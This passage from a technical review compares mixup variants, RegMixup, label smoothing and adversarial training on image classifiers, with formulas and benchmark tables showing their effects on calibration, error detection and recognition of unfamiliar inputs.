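The loss should be zero once $c$ exceeds $\tilde{c}$ by the margin $m$. It is added to the cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1. The margins are 2 for the CIFAR datasets and 1 for Tiny-ImageNet, which is odd because two confidences cannot differ by more than 1. As written, the loss would always push the two confidences apart at these margins, and every margin of 1 or more would have the same effect. Yet in the experiments, ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.0% at a margin of 2 to 13.1% at a margin of 5. The code may compare logits instead, which have a wider range.

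The other loss, M-NDCG, ranks several blends at once and borrows its form from a measure of search results. It orders a picture and its blends by the picture's share, with the unblended picture first. With $c_q$ as the confidence on the input in position $q$, $\lambda_q$ as its share and $Q$ inputs in total, the loss is

$$L = 1 - \frac{c_1 + \sum_{q=2}^{Q} c_q/\log_2(q+1)}{1 + \sum_{q=2}^{Q} \lambda_q/\log_2(q+1)}.$$

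Lower positions have smaller weights, so confidence on the clearest inputs lowers the loss most. But in the formula as printed, more confidence on any input lowers the loss. For example, with three blends at shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is lower when the network is fully confident on all four inputs than when its confidence falls with the share. The benefit must therefore come from the weights or from details that the formula leaves out.

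In the M-NDCG paper's own tests, M-NDCG had a lower ECE after temperature scaling than clean-data training in all six combinations of network and dataset, for example 1.1% against 2.6% for a 101-layer network on CIFAR-100. But its accuracy was lower in five of the six, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, so someone who chose mixup to improve accuracy would usually lose that benefit.

### Blending similar pictures more strongly

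Bouniot and colleagues keep the soft labels and change how strongly they blend each pair of pictures. They argue that a blend of two very different pictures is likely to resemble neither, so its label is more likely to be wrong. In one test, a network trained on unmixed pictures classified 10,000 blends. It gave a blend either of the original labels less often when the two pictures were less similar.

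Discarding distant pairs is the simplest remedy, but it helped only partly. With a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, mixing only the closer half of pairs gave an ECE of 1.9% after temperature scaling, compared with 2.5% for the more distant half. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 1.6% and 1.7%, both worse than the 0.8% from training on clean data. Discarding pairs also reduces the variety of mixed examples, which can lower accuracy.

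Their method, Similarity Kernel Mixup, keeps every pair and gives it its own alpha.

1. Pair each picture in the batch with a random partner, as in ordinary mixup.
2. Measure the squared distance between the two pictures' internal features in the network, and divide it by the average for the batch. Call the result $d$.
3. Compute an alpha for the pair:

$$\alpha = \tau_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d-1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right).$$

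4. Draw the blending weight from the Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, and blend the pictures and labels with it.

Bouniot and colleagues generally use $\tau_{\max}=1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}}=0.25$ for images. A pair at the average distance ($d=1$) then gets an alpha of 1. If $d$ is 0.8, alpha is about 5 and most blends are fairly even. If $d$ is 1.2, alpha is about 0.2 and most blends are close to one of the two original images. If $d$ is 1.5, alpha is 0.02 and the pair hardly mixes.

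Bouniot and colleagues also compared the fixes on a 101-layer network. Their table includes RegMixup, which trains on ordinary images and adds a mixup loss on strongly blended ones. The ECEs were measured after temperature scaling.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 94.0% | 0.58% | 74.3% | 1.82% | 65.7% | 1.62% |
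| Mixup | 94.8% | 1.47% | 77.5% | 2.58% | 67.8% | 1.93% |
| Unmixing in training | 95.3% | 0.93% | 77.2% | 2.39% | 68.0% | 1.52% |
| RankMixup | 94.4% | 0.70% | 77.3% | 2.12% | 65.4% | 1.48% |
| RegMixup | 95.9% | 1.27% | 78.9% | 2.66% | 69.8% | 0.84% |
| Similarity mixup | 95.0% | 0.47% | 78.2% | 1.11% | 67.6% | 1.06% |
| Similarity mixup with RegMixup | 96.0% | 0.93% | 79.6% | 1.54% | 69.1% | 1.06% |

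After temperature scaling, unmixing and ranking both did better than ordinary mixup, but they did not beat clean-data training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although they had in their own papers. Only similarity mixup on its own had a lower scaled ECE than clean-data training on all three datasets, and it was also more accurate on all three. Because similarity mixup still uses soft labels, this result is further evidence that soft labels do little harm when they match what the picture shows.

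The people who designed similarity mixup ran this comparison. They chose $\tau_{\text{std}}$ by cross-validation but used published settings for the rival methods, so an independent test might find a smaller advantage.

The repairs also differ in training time. With a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, one training pass took 17 seconds with ordinary mixup, 28 with similarity mixup, 46 with unmixing and 78 with RankMixup. Unmixing runs two blends for every pair and took nearly three times as long as ordinary mixup, although Wang and colleagues had described the extra computation for unmixing inside the network as negligible.

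If a developer can fit a temperature, ordinary mixup is worth using when it raises accuracy and lowers the NLL after scaling. If an ECE a few tenths of a point higher after scaling would matter in use, similarity mixup is the first fix to try. Without labelled validation data that resembles the inputs in use, the results before scaling matter more, and a small alpha such as 0.1 is safer for an overconfident network.

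## Recognising errors and unfamiliar inputs after mixup training

A system that rejects unfamiliar inputs, or refers uncertain predictions to a person, relies on how the network ranks inputs by confidence. Mixup often makes this ranking worse, even when it improves calibration.

### How ranking can worsen as calibration improves

Suppose two networks each classify four familiar pictures and get three of them right. They also receive two pictures from outside the ten classes.

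| Picture | Confidence, clean data | Confidence, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, right | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Ship, right | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Truck, right | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Dog, mistaken for a cat | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Circuit board | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Brick wall | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On the familiar pictures, the clean-trained network has an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 75%. The mixup network's average confidence is 75%, which matches its accuracy. But the clean-trained network ranks every familiar picture above both unfamiliar ones, for an AUROC of 100%, while the mixup network ranks the familiar picture higher in only five of the eight pairs, for an AUROC of 63%. The AUROC for separating the three right answers from the wrong one is 100% for the clean-trained network and 33% for the mixup network.

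Confidence fell on all six pictures, but it fell by 19 to 27 points on the correctly classified ones and by at most 10 on the unfamiliar ones, which changed their ranking by confidence. A drop that preserved the ranking would do no harm. Soft labels can change it because they limit confidence on pictures like those in the training set, while nothing in the loss lowers confidence as much on unfamiliar pictures such as circuit boards.

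### Conflicting results on unfamiliar pictures

Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup helps a network detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on STL-10, which has ten classes with 500 labelled training pictures each. When the unfamiliar inputs were pictures from ImageNet classes that the network had not seen, mixup with an alpha of 0.4 raised AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3%. For random noise with the same mean and variance as the training pictures, AUROC rose from 73.3% to 95.9%.

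Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *RegMixup*. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, mixup with an alpha of 0.3 raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.0% but cut the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's house numbers from 96.0% to 87.5%. They also tested a 50-layer ResNet and CIFAR-100, with three sets of unfamiliar pictures for each combination of network and training set. Mixup had the lower AUROC in 11 of the 12 cases, each averaged over five runs. The table averages over the three sets and also gives the temperature that best corrected each mixup network.

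| Network and training set | AUROC, clean data | AUROC, mixup | Fitted temperature, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 84.9% | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 86.2% | 0.82 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 1.09 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 78.0% | 1.21 |

Pinto and colleagues blame high entropy, meaning that the mixup network spreads its probability over several classes for almost every input, familiar or not. The temperatures partly support this explanation. AUROC fell more on CIFAR-10, where temperatures below 1 show that the mixup networks were underconfident. But the networks trained on CIFAR-100 also lost some AUROC even though they were still overconfident, so underconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

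The mixing strengths in the two studies are too similar to explain the disagreement. The scores probably don't explain it either. For most networks, Pinto and colleagues used a score based on the total size of the exponentiated logits, but they switched to entropy for mixup because the first score made its results worse, so their choice favours mixup.

The studies differ more in their training data and test pictures. A network trained on 500 pictures per class may benefit more from blended examples than one trained on CIFAR-10's 5,000. The largest gain was also on random noise, which Pinto and colleagues did not test. Such noise could be detected without a neural network, simply by comparing neighbouring pixels.

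Even for a single network, the same training method can improve detection of one set of unfamiliar pictures and worsen detection of another. CutMix, a relative of mixup, pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. With the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC against SVHN from 96.0% to 92.3% but raised it against Tiny-ImageNet from 86.4% to 91.7%.

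On balance, the evidence that mixup makes networks worse at recognising unfamiliar images is stronger than the evidence that it helps. The evidence of harm comes from repeated runs with two networks and two training sets, while the favourable result comes from one network trained on one small dataset.

### Checking the 56% figure for temperature scaling

Thulasidasan and colleagues also report that temperature scaling reduced the clean-trained network's AUROC from 80.6% to 56.2% on the ImageNet classes and from 73.3% to 54.2% on noise, both close to chance. They attribute the drops to scaling lowering confidence on familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike, but this cannot change AUROC unless many pairs of pictures change order when ranked by confidence.

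We can work out which pairs are able to swap. For a picture with confidence $c$ above 50%, let $o = (1-c)/c$ be the odds against the network's answer. With ten classes, a temperature $T$ above 1 can reverse the order of two pictures only if their odds differ by a factor of less than

$$9^{\,T-1}.$$

At a temperature of 1.5, the factor is 3, so a picture at 99% confidence can rank below one at 98% but never below one at 97%. The networks that Pinto and colleagues trained on clean data needed temperatures between about 1.2 and 1.5. If VGG-16 needed a similar temperature, a fall of 24 points would require about a quarter of all pairs to be this close in confidence and to swap order in the harmful direction.

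Later measurements also make the 56% figure look doubtful. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that temperature scaling barely changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, compared ways of recognising unfamiliar pictures with a network trained on CIFAR-10. One of them, ODIN, includes temperature scaling, and its average AUROC was close to that of plain confidence. The 56% figure probably reflects a fault in the experiment or an extreme temperature, and is not a good reason to avoid temperature scaling.

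### The choice of score

Scores other than confidence can also rank pictures. Choi and colleagues report that adding mixup did not consistently improve existing scores for recognising unfamiliar pictures, and could make them worse. Pinto and colleagues' switch to entropy also suggests that the sum of the exponentiated logits works poorly as a score after mixup.

Another score measures how far a picture's internal features are from those of the nearest training pictures, so it doesn't use the logits. In Choi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, this distance score had an average AUROC of 91.0% without mixup, compared with 87.9% for plain confidence. If mixup mainly affects the final layer, the distance score may also deteriorate less after mixup than plain confidence does, but a developer would need to test this.

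Mixup can help a network designed around it. Choi and colleagues train a network to output a vector of length one for a clear example, and they treat any deviation from that length as uncertainty. A blend of two classes lies between their directions, where the vector is shorter, so mixup gives the network examples of uncertainty that one-hot labels don't provide. Adding mixup raised the method's average AUROC from 85.0% to 89.4%.

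### RegMixup

RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on clean pictures and adds mixup as a second term. For a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and a blend $\tilde{x}_i$ with blended label $\tilde{y}_i$, the network minimises

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x_i),\, y_i\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(p(\tilde{x}_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\bigr),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $\eta$ weights the second term. Pinto and colleagues use $\eta = 1$. Each step processes both the clean batch and the blended one, so training takes about 1.5 times as long as on clean data, compared with 1.2 times for their version of mixup.

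RegMixup works best with a much larger alpha than ordinary mixup. When blends are the only training pictures, an alpha of 20 leaves almost none that look like the test pictures. On ImageNet, ordinary mixup's validation accuracy fell from 77.1% at an alpha of 0.1 to 71.5% at an alpha of 20. RegMixup avoids this mismatch because its first term supplies clean pictures alongside the strong blends. Its validation accuracy with the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose from 96.0% at an alpha of 0.1 to 97.3% at 20. Tuning for accuracy led to an alpha of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although anything from 5 to 30 gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.

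At an alpha of 20, about 80% of blends are between 40:60 and 60:40. These blends look different enough from real photographs that the network can give a clear photograph of a cat nearly 100% confidence and an even blend of cat and truck about 50% for each class. Pinto and colleagues tested this by blending 1,000 pairs of pictures from different classes at 20 ratios each. The network trained on clean pictures had low entropy at every ratio, while the mixup network had raised entropy at almost every ratio. With RegMixup, entropy was very low near the two original pictures and high in between.

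These are the results for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted pictures | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 96.1% | 76.6% | 88.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 83.1% | 89.6% | 96.7% | 90.2% |

RegMixup also had a higher AUROC than clean-data training in the other nine comparisons on the CIFAR collections, by 0.1 to 9.6 points. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark for recognising unfamiliar pictures, likewise reports that data augmentation helps, and cites RegMixup as an example.

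The benefit nearly disappears on a harder test. For networks trained on ImageNet, AUROC against ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult unfamiliar pictures, was 57.1% with RegMixup and 56.0% with clean data, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Blends of two known classes are only a stand-in for unfamiliar pictures, and a network may not respond to a picture of a circuit board, for example, as it does to a blend. Some methods therefore blend real outliers into the training pictures.

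Pinto and colleagues measured calibration using ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin. The table shows the ECE as a percentage, before and after temperature scaling.

| Training | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.27 → 1.34 | 3.02 → 1.45 | 5.30 → 3.84 | 9.47 → 2.94 |
| Mixup | 2.23 → 1.16 | 2.87 → 2.17 | 3.60 → 1.98 | 7.47 → 7.47 |
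| RegMixup | 0.67 → 0.50 | 1.40 → 0.94 | 2.47 → 1.76 | 3.92 → 1.53 |

RegMixup has the lowest error in every column, but one of the figures it is compared with looks wrong. The last mixup network has the same error before and after temperature scaling, even though its fitted temperature was 1.21.

Other groups found RegMixup less well calibrated. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), RegMixup networks trained on CIFAR-10 had ECEs of 2.8% and 4.8% before temperature scaling and about 1% afterwards. Bouniot and colleagues found that, after scaling, RegMixup had a higher ECE than clean-data training on both CIFAR datasets. RegMixup improves accuracy more consistently than calibration, and its networks still need a fitted temperature.

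### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Misclassification detection uses confidence to find the network's errors on familiar classes. Zhu and colleagues tested mixup on this task with four kinds of network and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows three of the four networks. Average risk is the error rate on accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, so it reflects the network's accuracy as well as how well confidence ranks its answers.

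| Network and data | AUROC, clean | AUROC, mixup | Average risk, clean | Average risk, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 0.99% | 1.51% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 91.2% | 0.49% | 0.62% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 91.2% | 0.62% | 0.86% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 87.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
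| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.5% | 86.3% | 6.7% | 6.5% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup improved the ResNet's ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but made its confidence less reliable for ranking correct predictions above errors. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to mixup lowering the confidence of correct predictions so much that it overlapped more with the confidence of errors. On CIFAR-100, mixup made the ranking only slightly worse, and the average risk fell for two of the three networks shown.

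On CIFAR-10, mixup seems to do harm mainly among the most confident answers. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the ResNet's right answers, mixup let through 41% of its errors, compared with 45% for clean-data training, a small difference relative to the variation between runs. But mixup's AUROC is lower overall, so it must do worse at stricter thresholds. Mixup may therefore do no harm when only the least certain answers are passed to a person, but it may let through more errors when only the most certain answers are accepted.

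Label smoothing shows the same pattern. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks on ImageNet and on street scenes, changing only the smoothing strength. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the network classified nearly everything, but raised it when the network abstained more often. At a required error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the networks trained with smoothing could classify almost no images.

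Their explanation comes from the gradient. Let $s$ be the smoothing strength, $K$ the number of classes and $q$ the true probability that the predicted class is right. Compared with one-hot labels, smoothing changes the gradient on the largest logit by

$$s\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, smoothing changes the gradient for the largest logit by 0.09 if the prediction is certainly right and by −0.01 if it is certainly wrong. Training moves a logit against its gradient, so smoothing pushes the largest logit down on right answers and very slightly up on wrong ones, which moves confident errors up the ranking.

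The effect is stronger on unfamiliar-looking pictures of familiar classes. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes and accepted only the most confident tenth of the model's answers. Of the 9,088 accepted answers, 168 were wrong without smoothing, 470 with a smoothing strength of 0.1 and 905 with a strength of 0.3. Drawings accounted for most of the increase.

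*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) notes that mixup also smooths labels, so the same mechanism may explain the results for mixup, though this has not been proven. Mixup also changes the pictures, and Xia and colleagues left it out of their experiments so that it wouldn't interfere with the labels.

One repair for label smoothing needs no retraining. It divides the logits by a measure of their overall size, tuned on validation data, and uses the largest result in place of confidence. In tests, this recovered most of the smoothed networks' lost ability to rank correct predictions above errors, and made little difference to clean-trained networks. It takes little computation to try on a mixup network, but any benefit there has to be checked using the validation risk-coverage curve.

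Another option is to change the optimiser instead of the labels. Zhu and colleagues combined two methods for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. One averages the weights over training, and the other minimises the loss at perturbed weights. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the combination raised AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% and lowered ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%, so ranking and calibration can improve together.

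Scores designed to recognise unfamiliar pictures are usually worse than confidence at detecting errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that many of them make errors harder to detect, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that scores based on internal features often do substantially worse than plain confidence. A developer may therefore need one score, such as feature distance, to detect unfamiliar pictures such as circuit boards, and plain confidence to detect misclassified cats. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* instead combines confidence with a measure of how typical a picture's features are of its predicted class. The combination did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data, and it requires no further training.

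## Adversarial training and its effect on confidence

Adversarial training lowers a network's confidence while leaving every label one-hot. Researchers developed it to protect networks against attackers who slightly change pictures to get them misclassified. It is a blunt way to improve uncertainty estimates, because most of the resulting networks are clearly underconfident on ordinary pictures and usually less accurate than networks trained on clean data.

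### The training loop

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst picture close to each training picture. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\text{CE}\bigl(p_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\epsilon$ for the limit on its size. The usual measure of size is the max-norm, the largest change to any pixel. With a limit of 8/255, which is standard for CIFAR-10, a pixel with a brightness of 200 can end up between 192 and 208. The picture looks almost the same to a person.

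No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for it on each batch.

1. Start from a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a small fixed amount, such as 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
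4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times in all.
5. Update the weights using the perturbed pictures and their original labels.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) uses the common settings of ten steps, random starts and a limit of 8/255. Each search step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so ten-step training takes about eleven times as much computation as training on clean data.

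### The effect on a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation does have a formula. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the margin be $m = y(w^\top x + b)$. The probability of the correct class is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Changing one input by $\epsilon$ changes the margin by at most $\epsilon$ times the size of that input's weight, and the worst perturbation does this for all inputs at once:

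$$m_{\text{adv}} = m - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. If a linear classifier's weights have an average absolute value of 0.0156, their absolute values sum to about 48, so an adversarial change of up to 8/255 in each pixel value can cut the margin by 1.5. Cutting a margin of 2 to 0.5 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.62 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.47.

Doubling the weights doubles both the margin and the amount an adversarial perturbation subtracts from it. Whether the weights keep growing during adversarial training depends on the examples that the perturbation pushes to the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose each input is a single number and the two classes mirror each other around zero. In each class, 80% of the examples lie 2 units from zero and 20% lie 0.5 units from it, all on the correct side. A boundary at zero separates the classes, so training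 on clean data makes the weight grow without limit, as Soudry and colleagues proved.

With a perturbation limit of 1, the first group moves to a distance of 1 and the second to −0.5, on the wrong side of the boundary. A larger weight now increases the loss on the second group, and the average loss is lowest at a weight of about 2.26. On the original inputs, this classifier has a confidence of 99% in the first group and 76% in the second. It classifies all of these inputs correctly with an average confidence of 94%, so it is underconfident.

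The labels are still hard, but no classifier can fit them on all the perturbed examples, and this keeps the logits from growing without limit. If a network could fit every perturbed example, that growth would resume.

Ledda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ambiguous inputs. Let $z$ be the true probability of a class, and suppose an attacker can shift the predicted probability by $\beta$ in either direction. The loss is then lowest when the network predicts

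$$z - \beta(2z-1).$$

For a true probability of 90% and a shift of 10 points, the best prediction is 82%. The derivation covers only two classes and treats $\beta$ as fixed, although in practice $\beta$ depends on the network.

### Small perturbations in deep ensembles

Adversarial training entered the uncertainty literature in a much milder form. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, average the predictions of several networks, usually five, that start from different random weights. As an optional extra, each network also trains on pictures perturbed in a single step:

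$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \text{CE}(p_\theta(x),y)\bigr).$$

The perturbation is limited to 1% of the input range, or 2.55 of 255 brightness levels, about a third of the standard 8. The loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean picture to the cross-entropy on the perturbed one, so half of the training signal still comes from clean data.

Their experiments tested the adversarial perturbations separately from the averaging. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the perturbations improved accuracy, NLL and Brier score at every ensemble size. They also worked better than random perturbations, so the direction of the change matters. On SVHN, a collection of house-number images, they helped a single network slightly and made less difference as the ensemble grew.

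On ten regression tasks, where the network predicts a number and its variance, adversarial training gave no significant benefit. On one task, which involved a ship's propulsion plant, it worsened a single network's negative log-likelihood (NLL) from −5.65 to −4.08. The NLL can be negative here because it uses a probability density. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps on some datasets but isn't strictly necessary, while averaging five networks improved uncertainty estimates in all their tests.

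### Comparing robust and ordinary networks

Stronger perturbations have a much larger effect on confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared each of 71 robust networks, which stay fairly accurate under attack, with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The robust networks came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

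On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, while the robust networks were less confident in both. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, but the robust networks were still more confident when they were right. On images with strong blur, noise, fog and similar corruptions, the robust networks were much less confident in their errors than the ordinary networks were.

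"Less over-confident" has a particular meaning in this paper. Overconfidence there is the average confidence in wrong answers, so any network that lowers all its confidences becomes less overconfident. Compare two invented networks:

| | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Confidence when right | 99% | 70% |
| Confidence when wrong | 85% | 45% |
| Average confidence | 98% | 66% |
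| Average confidence minus accuracy | +3 points | −19 points |

The robust network is far less overconfident by the paper's measure, but its calibration is much worse because its confidence is 19 points too low on average.

Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. The first figure cannot be an ordinary ECE, because a network with 95% accuracy could reach 0.67 only if its average confidence were below 40%, and these networks were highly confident. The figures may instead be the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin, which the paper's general formula allows. Some of the ordinary networks were also weak. One large wide residual network reached only 87.9% accuracy, while a robust version trained with extra data reached 91.1%.

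Ledda and colleagues give a clearer answer because they measured the signed gap between accuracy and confidence. They tested 23 robust networks from RobustBench on clean images and on images perturbed by a second kind of attack, meant to raise the network's confidence in its existing answer. The table shows average gaps in percentage points, where positive values mean underconfidence.

| Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence, clean | After an attack that raises confidence |
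|---|---|---|---|
| 15 networks, CIFAR-10 | 80–94% | +19 | +9 |
| 4 residual networks, ImageNet | 53–64% | +6 | −19 |
| 4 newer networks, ImageNet | 76–79% | +17 | +3 |

On clean pictures, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 7 of the 8 ImageNet networks were underconfident. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a typical robust CIFAR-10 network has an ECE of about 19% or more, compared with the 3.4% that Xie and colleagues got from ordinary training on the same dataset. Lower confidence therefore mostly made the ECE worse on clean pictures. It also gave some protection against attacks on the confidence itself, since most of the CIFAR-10 networks were still underconfident after those attacks.

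Adversarial training accounts for only part of the gap. Two of the newer ImageNet networks are ConvNeXts, and Hekler and colleagues found an ordinary ConvNeXt underconfident by about 9 points. Many of the CIFAR-10 networks also used extra data, weight averaging or modified losses. The only two networks that Ledda and colleagues describe as trained adversarially on just the original data were underconfident by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet. These figures are probably a better estimate of the effect of basic adversarial training.

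Other comparisons are less one-sided. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 11 robust ImageNet networks with matched ordinary ones. The robust networks' calibration error was about a fifth higher, though the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. *Soften to Defend* (2024) found that basic adversarial training gave a lower ECE on clean images than ordinary training. If ordinary training leaves a network overconfident, a method that lowers confidence, such as adversarial training or mixup, can improve calibration.

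Neither Grabinski and colleagues nor Ledda and colleagues report calibration after temperature scaling. A fitted temperature below 1 should remove much of the average underconfidence on clean images, but it would also remove the protection that underconfidence gives against attacks that raise confidence.

### Ranking errors and unfamiliar pictures

Scaling cannot fix confidence scores that rank correct and incorrect predictions poorly. Grabinski and colleagues' appendix lists AUROCs for using confidence to detect errors on CIFAR-10. The Square attack, in the last column, alters images by random search, without using gradients.

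| Network | Clean | PGD attack | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, ordinary | 89.6% | 9.4% | 83.5% |
| 18-layer ResNet, robust | 85.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 93.3% | 27.8% | 90.8% |
| Wide ResNet, robust | 88.5% | 96.4% | 98.2% |

On clean pictures, confidence was four to five points worse at identifying errors for each robust network. Under PGD, confidence was actively misleading for the ordinary networks and very informative for the robust ones. The high figures under the Square attack call for some caution because that attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes. This leaves many errors just across the decision boundary, where low confidence makes them easy to identify.

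On average, the CIFAR-10 networks ranked their answers on clean pictures about equally well with and without adversarial training. On corrupted pictures, the robust networks ranked their answers somewhat better overall, but worse when the corruption changed the colours or brightness, as fog, contrast and saturation do. Training on small, independent changes to pixels prepares a network poorly for a change that affects the whole picture in the same way.

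Robust networks can also be poor at recognising when an input is unfamiliar. Ledda and colleagues tested six robust wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the entropy of the prediction as the score. For ten unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100, AUROC was between 82% and 84%. For handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training pictures, five of the networks had an AUROC between 60% and 78%, and the sixth reached 94%. Perturbing the unfamiliar pictures to raise confidence lowered AUROC further. For the network that was best on digits, AUROC on the CIFAR-100 classes fell from 84% to 35%, well below chance.

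### The cost in accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. A version of their example has one strong feature and 900 weak ones. The label is 1 or −1, and the strong feature equals it in 95% of cases. Each weak feature is random, with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a variance of 1.

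A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move the mean of every weak feature to the other side of zero, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. A proof by Tsipras and colleagues implies that, in this example, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 99% is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

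The proof shows that such data can exist, but not that photographs behave this way. Hesse and colleagues object that accuracy and robustness were positively correlated across their 326 networks. However, most of those networks were not adversarially trained, and networks that are better overall may be both more accurate and more robust. In the 11 matched pairs, which better isolate the effect of adversarial training, average accuracy fell from 82% to 74%.

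TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, lets the developer set the balance between accuracy and robustness. It keeps the ordinary loss on the clean picture and adds a penalty for any difference between the clean and perturbed predictions:

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x),y\bigr) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\text{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two predictions are identical. The weight $\beta$, which is unrelated to the attacker's shift earlier, is often set to 6. A larger value protects the network more but usually lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

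It can also lower confidence more than the basic method, because flat predictions are easy to keep constant. In the linear example with a margin of 2 and a cut of 1.5, halving all the weights changes the losses as follows:

| Weights | Clean confidence | Basic adversarial loss | TRADES, $\beta=1$ | TRADES, $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88% | 0.47 | 0.30 | 1.14 |
| Halved | 73% | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

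The basic loss and TRADES with a weight of 1 both favour the more confident of two classifiers that make the same prediction. TRADES with a weight of 6 favours the less confident one, which has 73% confidence.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss of accuracy for all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. The last column compares robust networks with ordinary networks of identical architecture, where Bunzel could find a published accuracy for the ordinary network.

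| Dataset and perturbation limit | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
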